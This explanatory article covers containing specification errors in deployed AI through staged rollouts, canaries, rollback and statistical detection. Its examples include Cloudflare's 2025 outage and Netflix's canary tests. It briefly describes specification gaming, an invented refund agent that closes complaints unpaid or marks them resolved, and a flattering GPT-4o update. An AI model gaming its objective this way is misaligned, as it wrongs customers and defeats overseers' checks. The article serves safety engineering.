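# Limited release, staged rollout and blast radius: containing specification errors in deployed AI

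## What are a specification error, deployment scope and blast radius?

A specification is the objective, reward, rule or instruction that defines what an AI system should do. A specification error is a difference between what the specification tells the system to do and what the people who wrote it wanted. They do not find all such errors in advance, so companies that deploy AI systems also try to limit the damage from the ones that are missed. These companies release a new system to a few users first, or restrict what it can spend and change. Most of these practices come from large online services, where engineers developed them to deal with ordinary software faults. Specification errors are harder to deal with because the system is correctly following its specification.

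Deployment scope is how many users, copies, tasks, places and permissions a system has, and how long it has them. Blast radius is the most damage one error can do before somebody stops it.

### Specification errors and ordinary bugs

A specification error occurs when a program does what its specification says and the result is still wrong, whereas a bug is a failure to do what the specification says. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) includes two lost Mars missions that illustrate the difference. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter after a bug in which programmers coded its trajectory models in imperial instead of metric units. On Mars Polar Lander, engineers knew that the touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs deployed, but the software requirements never mentioned it, so a program could meet every written requirement and still mistake that signal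 for touchdown.

Verification checks whether a product matches its requirements. Validation checks whether it behaves in the ways its users want, and only in those ways (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*). Verification can catch a bug, but a specification error passes even a mathematical proof, because the proof uses the specification as its standard. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. That is an expert's generalisation and not a count, but it suggests that errors which pass verification are not rare.

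Machine-learning researchers use a related term, specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A specification error is the fault in the text that allows this behaviour. The error can cause harm even when the system does not search for loopholes. A system may handle nearly every case as its designers hoped and go wrong only in a few unusual ones.

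### The refund agent

An invented example makes this concrete. A company gives an AI agent the job of handling complaints from customers who want refunds, under the rule "every open complaint is eventually closed". In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about change over time, the rule is

G(open → F closed).

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) explains that a formula in this logic is true or false of an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, where each state determines which basic statements hold at that moment. G means "always", so G φ holds at a given moment if φ holds then and at every later moment. F means "eventually", so F φ holds if φ holds then or at some later moment. The arrow means "if … then". The rule therefore requires that whenever a complaint has the status "open", it has the status "closed" at that moment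 or a later one.

Suppose now that the agent receives a valid complaint and closes it two steps later without paying anything.

| Moment | Open? | Closed? | Refund paid? | Does "open → F closed" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | no | yes, the status is "closed" at moment 2 |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes, for the same reason |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes, since "open" is false |
| every later moment | no | yes | no | yes, since "open" is false |

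The last column is true in every row, so the formula is true. The formula has no term for refunds, so the refund column doesn't affect the result. An agent that closes complaints without reading them therefore satisfies the rule as fully as one that refunds every customer.

The rule is realistic. It has a standard form called Response, in which one event must always be followed by another. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92% fitted a small set of patterns, including Response.

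The rule also sets no deadline, because F only requires that a complaint be closed eventually. A complaint that has been open for a year does not yet break the rule, since someone may close it tomorrow. Logicians call this kind of rule a liveness property ("something good eventually happens"), unlike a safety property ("nothing bad ever happens"), and no finite record can prove that a liveness property has failed. In practice, people would still notice a bug that left complaints open because the queue would grow, whereas wrongful closures shorten the queue.

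The company could add a second rule, G(closed → resolved), which allows a complaint to have the status "closed" only if it also counts as resolved. This blocks the route in the table, but the rule now depends on what counts as "resolved". If the agent fills in that field itself, it can still close an unresolved complaint by marking it resolved.

In the example, the service handles 1,000,000 complaints a day. The agent wrongly closes 1 in 2,000 of them, or 500 a day.

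### Why review misses such errors

The hole in the refund rule is easy to see after reading the table. Finding one without a hint is harder, and there is some experimental evidence of how much harder. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic above that also handles continuous measurements and time limits. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification of how the blue team could move. For each one, they had to choose between three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and still loses, which is a simple case of a specification error.

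Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" could have expected 50%. Most answers were correct for valid specifications but incorrect for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped after finding one winning plan, although the question was about all plans.

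Accuracy rose only weakly with familiarity with formal methods (a rank correlation of 0.28), and the 13 participants who knew the field well were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Replacing the formulas with English text or decision trees made no significant difference. The same researchers also looked at 25 papers claiming that people can interpret specifications of this kind, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

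Hurley and colleagues ran a follow-up in which 55 people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Some participants had to draw three winning routes that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that met it before answering "invalid". This raised the average time from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40 but did not significantly improve accuracy. On faulty specifications, the people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rule, so they could follow it but missed the losing route it allowed.

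The follow-up did not reproduce the bias towards approval, since participants did about equally well on valid and invalid specifications. The evidence for low accuracy therefore seems stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Both experiments used an abstract game and many novices, and Siu and colleagues do not treat their figure as a measure of real-world review. A manager who has handled refunds for years would probably do better on the complaint rule. But "win the game" is a far clearer intention than "treat customers fairly", and real formulas can be much longer. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between the call and the opening of its doors, a rule that needs five nested "until" clauses in linear temporal logic.

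One participant in the follow-up described a more promising method, which was to imagine the robot was trying to lose. For the refund rule, this means imagining an agent that empties its queue at the lowest possible cost and asking whether the rule would stop it.

The difficulty remains when a language model drafts the formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the faults in failed machine translations of written requirements. In 32 instances the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the requirement was violated, as with the refund rule. These counts cover only failed translations, so they don't measure how often models fail.

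### Deployment scope and the harm product

If review lets some errors through, the damage depends on how widely the company uses the system. A simple product gives the size:

harm = cases handled per day × error rate × harm per error × days until stopped.

"Error rate" here means the share of cases that go wrong, and a single specification error can cause all of those failures. If an unpaid refund costs a customer $40 on average and the company takes ten days to notice and stop the agent, the harm is 1,000,000 × 1/2,000 × $40 × 10, or $200,000. If the agent had handled only 1% of complaints over the same ten days, the harm would have been $2,000.

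Each dimension of deployment scope affects one or more of these factors. The number of users and the number of copies both affect the number of cases. One agent program may run as thousands of copies at once, and because the copies share a specification, they tend to go wrong on the same cases. A time limit on the deployment caps the last factor. The range of tasks affects the error rate, because a rule written for late parcels may fit badly once the agent also handles disputed subscriptions. Permissions mostly affect the harm per error. An agent that can only change a complaint's status does less damage in one step than one that can also close the customer's account.

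The product estimates the harm from an error of known frequency. Blast radius is an upper bound that holds even when the frequency is unknown. A 1% release that ends after ten days can mishandle at most 100,000 complaints, however bad the rule is. A full release with no end date exposes another million complaints every day.

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running online services, applies the same arithmetic to ordinary faults. In its example, a defective version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The chapter calls this a very simple model, and two of its assumptions matter for AI agents. First, the model counts only failed requests and leaves out incidents such as data leaks, which do not scale with traffic. One copy with access to the whole customer database can leak all of it, even in a 1% release. Second, the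 model assumes that detection and rollback take about as long in a small release as in a full one. That is plausible for crashes, which monitoring detects automatically, but much less so for the refund agent, whose errors come to light mainly when customers complain. A 1% release wrongs five customers a day instead of 500, so there are fewer complaints to reveal the error.

### Canaries, control groups, gate metrics and rollback

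A staged rollout is the usual way to limit scope at launch. The developer releases the system to growing shares of users or machines and decides at each stage whether to continue or stop.

A canary is the small first group that receives a new version while the rest keep the old one. The name comes from the birds that miners carried to detect gas. A control group consists of comparable users or machines that keep the old version during the same period. A gate metric is a measurement used to decide whether the rollout moves to its next stage. Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier version.

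Some companies use software to connect these steps. According to the article *Canary Release*, the online company IMVU pioneered a system that monitors business metrics and automatically rolls a release back when one of them worsens by a statistically significant amount. Such a system depends on the choice of metric. If the refund company gates its rollout on the share of complaints closed within a day, the agent will pass easily. A metric that repeats the mistake in the specification will count the error as a success, much as OpenAI's trial results favoured a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. The share of customers who write in again within two weeks would be a better metric. Rollback stops further wrongful closures but does not reopen complaints the agent has already closed.

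Limiting scope reduces exposure, as the harm product shows, and also preserves a comparison. While some customers remain on the old system, the company can check whether the new one treats people worse over the same days, with the same products and weather. After a full release, it can only compare the new system's results with the old system's earlier results. Google advises against relying on that comparison because time is one of the largest sources of change in any measurement. A company that switches versions on a Monday would be comparing a working day with a weekend, and one that switched its refund service in early January would be comparing the new agent's first weeks with the holiday season.

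The comparison also requires the company to keep separate figures for each version. In Google's example, the error rate is 1% across the whole service, which may be hard to tell from background noise, but 20% in the canary and very low in the control group. If the refund agent handles 1% of complaints, it wrongly closes 5 in a million complaints across the whole service and 5 in 10,000 within the canary.

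## How does a staged rollout limit the harm from an error?

A staged rollout reduces the blast radius of a specification error but doesn't make the error less likely, a point Brooker (2022) makes about software faults in general in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*. It reduces the blast radius only if enough time passes between increments for trouble to appear and somebody is looking for it. How much harm a rollout prevents therefore depends on how the company notices an error and how quickly it can then stop the system.

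### The steps of a rollout

Engineers can test a new version before it affects any customer. They copy live requests to it while the old version keeps answering them, then either discard the new version's responses or compare them with the old version's. This is called shadow testing, though Google calls it teeing. Uber reports that it uses shadow testing in more than 75% of its critical online machine learning applications.

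A shadow copy of the refund agent would decide every complaint without acting on its decisions. The company could then list the complaints that the agent would have closed but its staff refunded, and anyone who read the list would see the error. The test can't reproduce customers' reactions, because no customer receives the agent's reply and writes back to object. In a longer exchange, the customer's second message answers the old system's first reply. The company must also disconnect the copy from the payment system, or some customers will get their refund twice.

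Next, the company gives the new version a small share of real work, preferably chosen at random so that the canary and the control group are alike. The canary can still affect the control group if both serve the same person. Google describes a case in which the canary handles a user's first request and its answer changes the second, which goes to the control group. If the refund company assigned each complaint separately, a customer whom the agent had turned away might complain again and land in the control group, where the repeat complaint would count against the old system. The company can avoid this by assigning each customer to one group for all their complaints.

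Some companies choose the first group by other criteria. The cloud provider AWS (2021) starts in a region with few requests, to limit the damage from an error, then moves to one with many, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. This order makes sense for safety, but a quiet region may differ from a busy one in ways unrelated to the new version.

The control group is rarely isolated from the canary, because the two usually share databases, networks and staff. If customers whom the agent has turned away call the company's only help line, waiting times rise for both groups and the difference between them shrinks. Google therefore recommends setting absolute limits on performance as well as comparing the groups. A first product has no earlier version to compare with, and Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* restricts staged rollouts on its app store to updates.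 A company launching its first refund agent could use its human staff as the control group.

A waiting period follows each stage. In a typical AWS schedule, the new code first runs on a single machine that serves at most 10% of the requests in its area, and the company waits at least an hour. It waits at least 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later group of regions. The change reaches the whole world in four or five business days. AWS also requires a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, before a stage can end. Brooker explains that neither measure is enough alone, because waiting achieves nothing if nobody uses the system, and a count of requests can miss seasonal patterns. Even with both, 100 requests are far too few to reliably reveal a rare error. In 100 complaints, the refund agent has only about a 5% chance of making at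 least one wrongful closure.

During the wait, software monitors the gate metrics. AWS lists failed requests, slow responses, processor load and errors in logs, and keeps separate alarms for the first machine. If an alarm goes off, the system automatically returns to the old version. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes the same sequence for machine-learning models. None of these alarms would go off for the refund agent, because it responds quickly and never crashes. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) notes that automatic rollback needs a meaningful signal of quality, which companies that deploy models often don't have. Google suggests starting with clear signs such as crashes and adding metrics that need more data at later, larger stages. For the refund agent, repeat complaints could become a gate metric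 once a few thousand customers have had time to write back.

A stopping rule turns these measurements into a decision. Many such rules compare the canary with the control group and stop when the gap is too large. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead set a budget for harm. The cost of a release is the difference between the outcomes of the users who received the new version and the outcomes those same users would have had with the old one. Nobody can observe the latter, so the algorithm estimates them from the control group. The company chooses a budget B, a negative number that represents the largest loss it will accept, and a tolerance δ. The rollout must then satisfy

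P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is the total effect on everyone who has received the new version. Before each stage, the algorithm picks the largest group that keeps the risk of overspending within that stage's part of δ, up to half of all users. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version. The refund company might accept a loss of $2,000, or 50 unpaid refunds, with a tolerance of 5%. A 1% release would use up about $200 of that budget a day. As with any gate metric, the company must record the right outcome: if it counts closed complaints as gains, the algorithm will expand the release.

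If nothing triggers the stopping rule, the company expands to the next share and repeats the process. If something does, it rolls back.

### What a small release saves

In the refund example, there are N = 1,000,000 complaints a day and the error rate is p = 1/2,000. An agent that receives a share f of the complaints wrongly closes f·N·p of them a day.

Suppose the company notices the error after K bad cases, perhaps because a supervisor investigates once 15 customers have reported the same thing. The K-th case occurs after K/(f·N·p) days. The company then needs L more days to find the cause and stop the agent, during which another f·N·p·L complaints go wrong. In total,

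harm ≈ K + f·N·p·L.

With K = 15 and L = 1, a full release causes 15 + 500 = 515 wrongful closures and a 1% release causes 15 + 5 = 20. However, the full release reaches its fifteenth case in 43 minutes, while the 1% release takes three days. The share f affects only the second term of the formula, so a small release still affects the first 15 customers but reduces the number affected afterwards, while the company works out what to do.

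Noticing may instead depend on the calendar. The company might audit a sample of the agent's closures every week, and since 1 in 2,000 of its cases goes wrong in a release of any size, an audit of a given number of them is about as likely to find the error in a small release as in a full one. If detection takes a fixed time of T days,

harm ≈ f·N·p·(T + L).

With T = 7 and L = 1, this gives 4,000 wrongful closures for a full release and 40 for a 1% release. Harm now falls in proportion to f. The table adds two variations on the first case.

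| When the company notices | Time to stop | Full release | 1% release |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 15 bad cases | 1 day | 515 (noticed in 43 minutes) | 20 (noticed in 3 days) |
| After 15 bad cases | 1 hour | 36 (noticed in 43 minutes) | 15 (noticed in 3 days) |
| After 1,000 bad cases | 1 day | 1,500 (noticed in 2 days) | 1,005 (noticed in 200 days) |
| After 7 days | 1 day | 4,000 | 40 |

When detection depends on the number of bad cases, K, the benefit of a small release depends on how K compares with N·p·L, the number of bad cases a full release produces while the company reacts. If N·p·L is much larger than K, a small release prevents nearly all the harm. This is usually the case for severe faults that are easy to notice and slow to fix. If K is much larger, both releases harm about K people, and the small one mainly delays detection. In the third row, the small release prevents a third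 of the harm but leaves the error in service for more than six months.

Ordinary canaries don't last that long, and one that ends too early may not reduce the harm at all. Suppose the refund company runs its 1% release for one day. Five wrongful closures occur, too few for anyone to notice, and the company moves to full release. Ten more follow in about half an hour, and the company notices the error. Another 500 occur during the day it takes to react, so the total is 515, the same as without a canary.

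Real rollouts usually reach a larger share of users at each stage. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule for app developers, in which a random sample of users with automatic updates receives the new version without notice. If the refund company gave its agent the same shares of complaints, the numbers would be as follows.

| Day | Share with the new version | Wrongful closures that day | Total so far |
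|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2% | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 5% | 25 | 40 |
| 4 | 10% | 50 | 90 |
| 5 | 20% | 100 | 190 |
| 6 | 50% | 250 | 440 |
| 7 | 100% | 500 | 940 |

A company that notices the error after 15 wrongful closures would do so at the end of day 2. If the rollout continued during the day it took to react, the total would reach 40, still far below 515. A company that notices only after seven days would have 940 wrongful closures by then, more than half of them from the last day. A day later it would have 1,440, compared with 40 if the rollout had stayed at 1%. This kind of schedule works well for errors that appear within two or three days, but much less well for slower ones unless someone pauses the rollout. Apple lets developers pause for up to 30 days in total. It also lets anyone download the new version manually at any time, so its percentages are not a strict cap on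 exposure.

The formulas leave out the harm of delaying a good version. If the refund agent were better than the old system, a week at 1% would deny the improvement to 99% of customers. Li and colleagues point out that this loss adds up quickly for companies that release thousands of features a year. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a related trade-off on 13 data streams that change over time, so prediction models trained on them gradually become outdated. Their system retrains a model when its accuracy drops and puts each retrained model through a two-stage canary. Its score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and rollback with it, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams.

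That is decent evidence that a canary can do more harm than it prevents when updates take few resources and usually help. But the score gives every wrong prediction the same weight, so the result doesn't apply to rare errors that are far more harmful than an ordinary mistake.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In November 2025 it sent a faulty file to its whole network at once, and a large part of that traffic failed (Cloudflare, 2025). The cause was an engineering fault rather than an AI system following a badly written objective, so the case illustrates only how quickly an error spreads when nothing contains it.

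One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model bases its estimate on traits listed in a feature file. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network, because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that produced the file. The query that generated the file listed a table's columns without specifying the database, so under the new permissions it also returned duplicates from a second database. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that read the file had set aside memory for at most 200. The new file contained more than 200, so the newest version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling program crashed when it read the file, and visitors to customers' websites got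 error pages.

The engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster after another. This gave no protection, because a file produced by running the query on any updated part went to the whole network. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because whenever the query ran on a part with the old permissions, it produced a good file and the whole network recovered, then failed again some minutes later. The engineers suspected an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, coincidentally went down at the same time.

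According to the account's timeline, customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28 (its opening paragraph gives 11:20). An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers first investigated a storage service that was returning errors, and at 13:05 they reduced the damage by letting two services bypass the newer program. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file had triggered the failure. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent a good one to the whole network. Most services then recovered, but others needed restarting, and a backlog of log-in attempts slowed the customer dashboard for part of the afternoon. Everything was working again at 17:06.

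In the first formula, K was tiny and L was about three hours. Cloudflare noticed the problem within minutes, and nearly all the harm came afterwards, while the file was on every machine. A small first release would have prevented most of the harm.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic-handling program, which read the same file and did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. This failure is more like the refund agent's because an alarm that counts error pages would not detect it. The customers on the older program also could not serve as a control group for the file, because it affected them too.

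Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, beginning with those on free plans. A release could revert automatically at any stage. But configuration changes, which alter the settings of software already in place, went through a separate system that reached 90% of servers within seconds. A second outage, on 5 December, began with another instant configuration change and affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare responded with "Fail Small", which put configuration changes through the same staged process as software. Each team had to define how to measure success, the stages of the rollout and what to do if it failed.

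In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished this work. A new internal system bundles configuration changes into packages, releases them gradually and reverts them if the metrics worsen. Software that receives an unreadable file now keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare believes the November fault would today reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The company says "most" internal configuration changes now go out gradually, so some still do not.

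The distinction between software and configuration matters for AI agents because their specifications are often configuration. The refund rule might be a line in the agent's written instructions, which an employee can edit in a minute. A company that tests every new model on 1% of customers but changes the instructions for everyone at once has the same gap Cloudflare had. AWS closes it by releasing configuration changes in stages, with the same safeguards as code.

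### What rollback restores

Rollback restores only the software, and even that can fail. Amazon has found that the most common obstacle is a change in how programs store or exchange data. If a new version starts compressing the records it saves, the old version can't read them after a rollback. Amazon therefore makes such a change in two releases. The first version can read both formats but still writes the old one. The second, usually released a few days later, starts writing the new format. Engineers can roll back either version to the one before it, but they can't go from the second back to the original software, which can't read the new records. They also rehearse the rollback in a test environment before the release. The refund company would need to take the same precautions if its agent recorded decisions in a form that the old complaints system couldn't read.

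Stopping a rollout does not always undo it. When a developer halts a staged release on Google's app store, no more users get the new version, but those who already have it keep it until the developer publishes a corrected one. Developers who publish the weights of their AI models have even less control, because they cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Withdrawing a system does not undo what it did while it was running. Brooker observes that rolling back cannot repair data that the new version has corrupted, lost or leaked, and he includes queued requests and tasks already under way. If the refund agent has sent a batch of closures to another program, that program may continue processing them after the agent is withdrawn. Money that an agent has paid out by mistake stays in other people's accounts until the company recovers it. Withdrawal also does not reverse decisions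 that people made on a system's advice. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, the choices that users had made because of it remained.

The refund company therefore has to repair the damage separately. It must find the wrongful closures, reopen them and pay, and by then some customers will have bought a replacement or given up on the company. A small release also makes the repair easier. In the example with K = 15 and L = 1, the 1% release runs for four days, so staff have to find 20 wrongful closures among 40,000 complaints. After the full release, they have to find 515 among more than a million. In both cases they need a record of which version handled each complaint. They can't rely on the status field, because the agent has marked all those complaints as closed.

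## How large must a first release be to reveal an error?

A canary release can end with no bad cases on record. How much the company can then infer about a full release depends on how many cases the canary handled and how many of its errors anyone would have recognised.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system goes wrong in a share p of cases and the cases are independent. The chance that n cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate would rarely produce a long clean run, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

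(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n cases pass without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They wrote for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their endoscopic operations had no deaths or complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now want companies to apply it to side effects that never occurred in a trial.

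A 1% canary of the refund agent handles 10,000 complaints in a day. If it closes none of them wrongly, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful closures is 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 a day at full release. To lower that bound to one a day, the company would need three million complaints with no wrongful closures, which would take 300 days at 1%.

The rule also gives the size of canary needed to find an error of a given frequency. A canary of 3/p cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad case, so an error that affects 1 complaint in 2,000 requires 6,000 complaints. That number doesn't depend on how much traffic a company has, so a percentage of traffic is a poor guide. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests trying a changed prompt on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At the refund company this means at least 50,000 complaints, which is more than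 enough if someone recognises every error. A company with 10,000 complaints a day would see between 500 and 2,000, and the same error would be absent from 78% of canaries of 500 complaints and 37% of canaries of 2,000.

The figure of 300 a day is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions. Calculating an expected value requires an assumption about how likely each error rate was before the canary began. If the company considered all rates equally likely, its expected rate after 10,000 clean cases is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 wrongful closures a day. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 50. Since even these supposedly neutral assumptions give different answers, the paper recommends using whatever is already known,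 such as the record of similar agents.

A canary with no failures is weaker evidence about each kind of case than about the total, because n for a subgroup counts only the cases in that subgroup. If 2% of complaints concern disputed subscriptions, the canary contains only 200 of them, and the agent could have a 1.5% failure rate on such complaints and still have handled all 200 correctly.

### Errors that nobody recognises

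The calculation so far assumes that somebody recognises every bad case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. The refund company has to ask the same question, because a customer who loses a small sum may not complain, and an employee who sees a complaint may assume the refusal was routine.

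Let r be the share of bad cases that somebody recognises. The chance of recognising none in n cases is then

(1 − r·p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·r·p).

With 10,000 complaints, an error rate of one in 2,000 and only one in ten errors recognised, the exponent is −0.5 and the chance of recognising no errors is 61%. The canary will probably look clean even though about five complaints have been wrongly closed. The upper bound on the error rate also rises, from 3/n to 3/(r·n), so a clean result is consistent with up to 3,000 wrongful closures a day at full release.

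Vets who monitor animal diseases have the same difficulty. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* examined surveillance of scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, in 20 European countries, where tests found an average of 0.65 atypical cases per 1,000 animals. In a country that had tested 4,092 sheep, surveillance would miss a disease this common 7% of the time if it recognised every case among the sheep tested, and 26% of the time if it recognised half.

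For the refund agent, the canary needs the following number of complaints for a 95% chance that somebody recognises at least one wrongful closure.

| Share recognised | Complaints needed | Time at a 1% release | Wrongful closures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 14 hours | 3 |
| 1 in 2 | 12,000 | 29 hours | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 60,000 | 6 days | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 600,000 | 60 days | 300 |

The last column equals 3/r and doesn't depend on how common the error is. A rarer error takes longer to detect but wrongs the same number of people before then. To reduce that number, the company has to get better at recognising errors, because a larger or longer canary won't help. The company could have staff read a random sample of closed complaints in full. If they read a tenth of them and catch every error there, r is at least 1 in 10, whatever the customers do. The company can check the readers'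 accuracy by adding known wrongful closures to the sample. If r is zero because the company's metrics don't record this kind of harm, a canary of any size will miss the error.

### False positives and the control group

Some customers write back even after a fair refusal, so a reply can be a false positive, like a veterinary test result that flags a healthy animal. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that allows for both missed cases and false positives. Investigators set a cut-off for the number of positive results. If the count stays at or below it, they can be, say, 95% confident that the disease is rarer than a level they chose beforehand. The refund company could use this method if it knew how often customers write back without good reason. If it doesn't know, it can measure that rate in the control group.

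This background noise makes a rare error much harder to find. Suppose 1% of customers write back whatever the company does. Among 10,000 complaints, that means about 100 repeat complaints, and random variation will often move the total by ten, so five more from wronged customers would be hard to notice. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 1.05% needs about 250,000 complaints in the canary, which takes 25 days with a 1% release. This assumes that the control group is much larger and that every wronged customer writes back. If only half do, the rise is half as large and the test needs four times as many complaints.

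Having someone read the hundred or so repeat complaints each day would be far quicker. A reader who can tell wrongful closures from fair ones removes most of the noise, and the required number falls back towards the values in the table.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Few companies would run a canary for 25 days without looking at the results. But an ordinary significance test is only reliable if they look once, at a sample size chosen in advance. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions are equally good. A company that looks once and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5% will raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions.

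If the company checks every day and stops at the first significant result, each check adds to the risk of stopping because of a chance difference. A random gap can end the rollout on Wednesday even if it would have closed by Thursday. The total risk is less than the sum of the daily risks because successive checks share most of their data, but it still grows with each check.

In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups. They ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs, with a 5% threshold. Two ordinary tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 comparisons. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks, raised none. All three work at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeatedly run tests designed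 to be run only once. They warn that developers who spend time looking for faults that don't exist will stop trusting the canary.

A bet shows how a sequential test limits false alarms. Suppose the refund company divides complaints equally between the agent and its human staff, and counts the wrongful closures that reviewers confirm. If the two are equally good, the next wrongful closure is as likely to come from either side. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1, gains half of their current money each time the agent is responsible, and loses half each time the staff are. The game is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were more than 1 in 20, the gambler could stop there and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The company can therefore check the gambler's total after every wrongful closure and raise the alarm when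 it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole test.

If the agent is responsible for the first eight wrongful closures, the gambler has about $26 and the company stops. Six in a row would already be significant in an ordinary two-sided test, so in this case being able to check the results at any time means that two more customers are wronged before the company stops.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, develop a general test of this kind. Their bet covers every possible split of the errors between the groups, so nobody has to guess in advance how much worse the new version is. In the example, their test would also stop at eight in a row. The groups can differ in size. A canary with 1% of the traffic should produce 1% of the errors if the versions are equally good. Because the test uses only which group each error came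 from, it remains valid when traffic and error rates change during the day, provided the changes affect both groups equally. Lindon and Malek compare this to an old experiment in which two guns were fired simultaneously at the same target, so that gusts of wind changed the accuracy of both but the comparison between them remained fair.

### Netflix's canary tests

One of the metrics in Netflix's canary tests is play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the film. Comparing average delays could miss a serious fault, because a new version might make most films start slightly sooner and a few start very late. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution. If F(x) is the share of films that start within x milliseconds, the hypothesis that the new version is no worse is

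F_new(x) ≥ F_old(x) for every x.

The test rejects this hypothesis if, for some x, the new version starts a smaller share of films within time x. For metrics where neither higher nor lower values are clearly better, the hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal.

The method draws a band around each version's measured distribution. Each band has a high probability of containing the true distribution at all sample sizes simultaneously. The test raises an alarm if, at any point, the new version's band lies entirely on the worse side of the old version's. If the new version is no worse, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, a level the developer chooses. Allowing repeated looks at the data requires a wider band. With 10,000 observations in one group and α = 5%, the band extends 2.8 percentage points either side of the measured share, compared with 1.4 for a test that allows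 only one look.

In one canary, the test detected longer play delays after about 65 seconds, at α = 1%. The median delay had risen by 11 to 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug prevented films from playing on several kinds of device. The test detected the drop in successful starts in about 11 seconds, from the longer gaps between them. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier single-use tests would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases.

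The company chose to publish these two successes, and they don't show how many faults the method misses. Both faults were also common enough to change the figures within seconds on a very busy service. A rarely used device produces data slowly, so the test takes longer. Usage also changes during a longer test, but the method for counts assumes a steady pattern.

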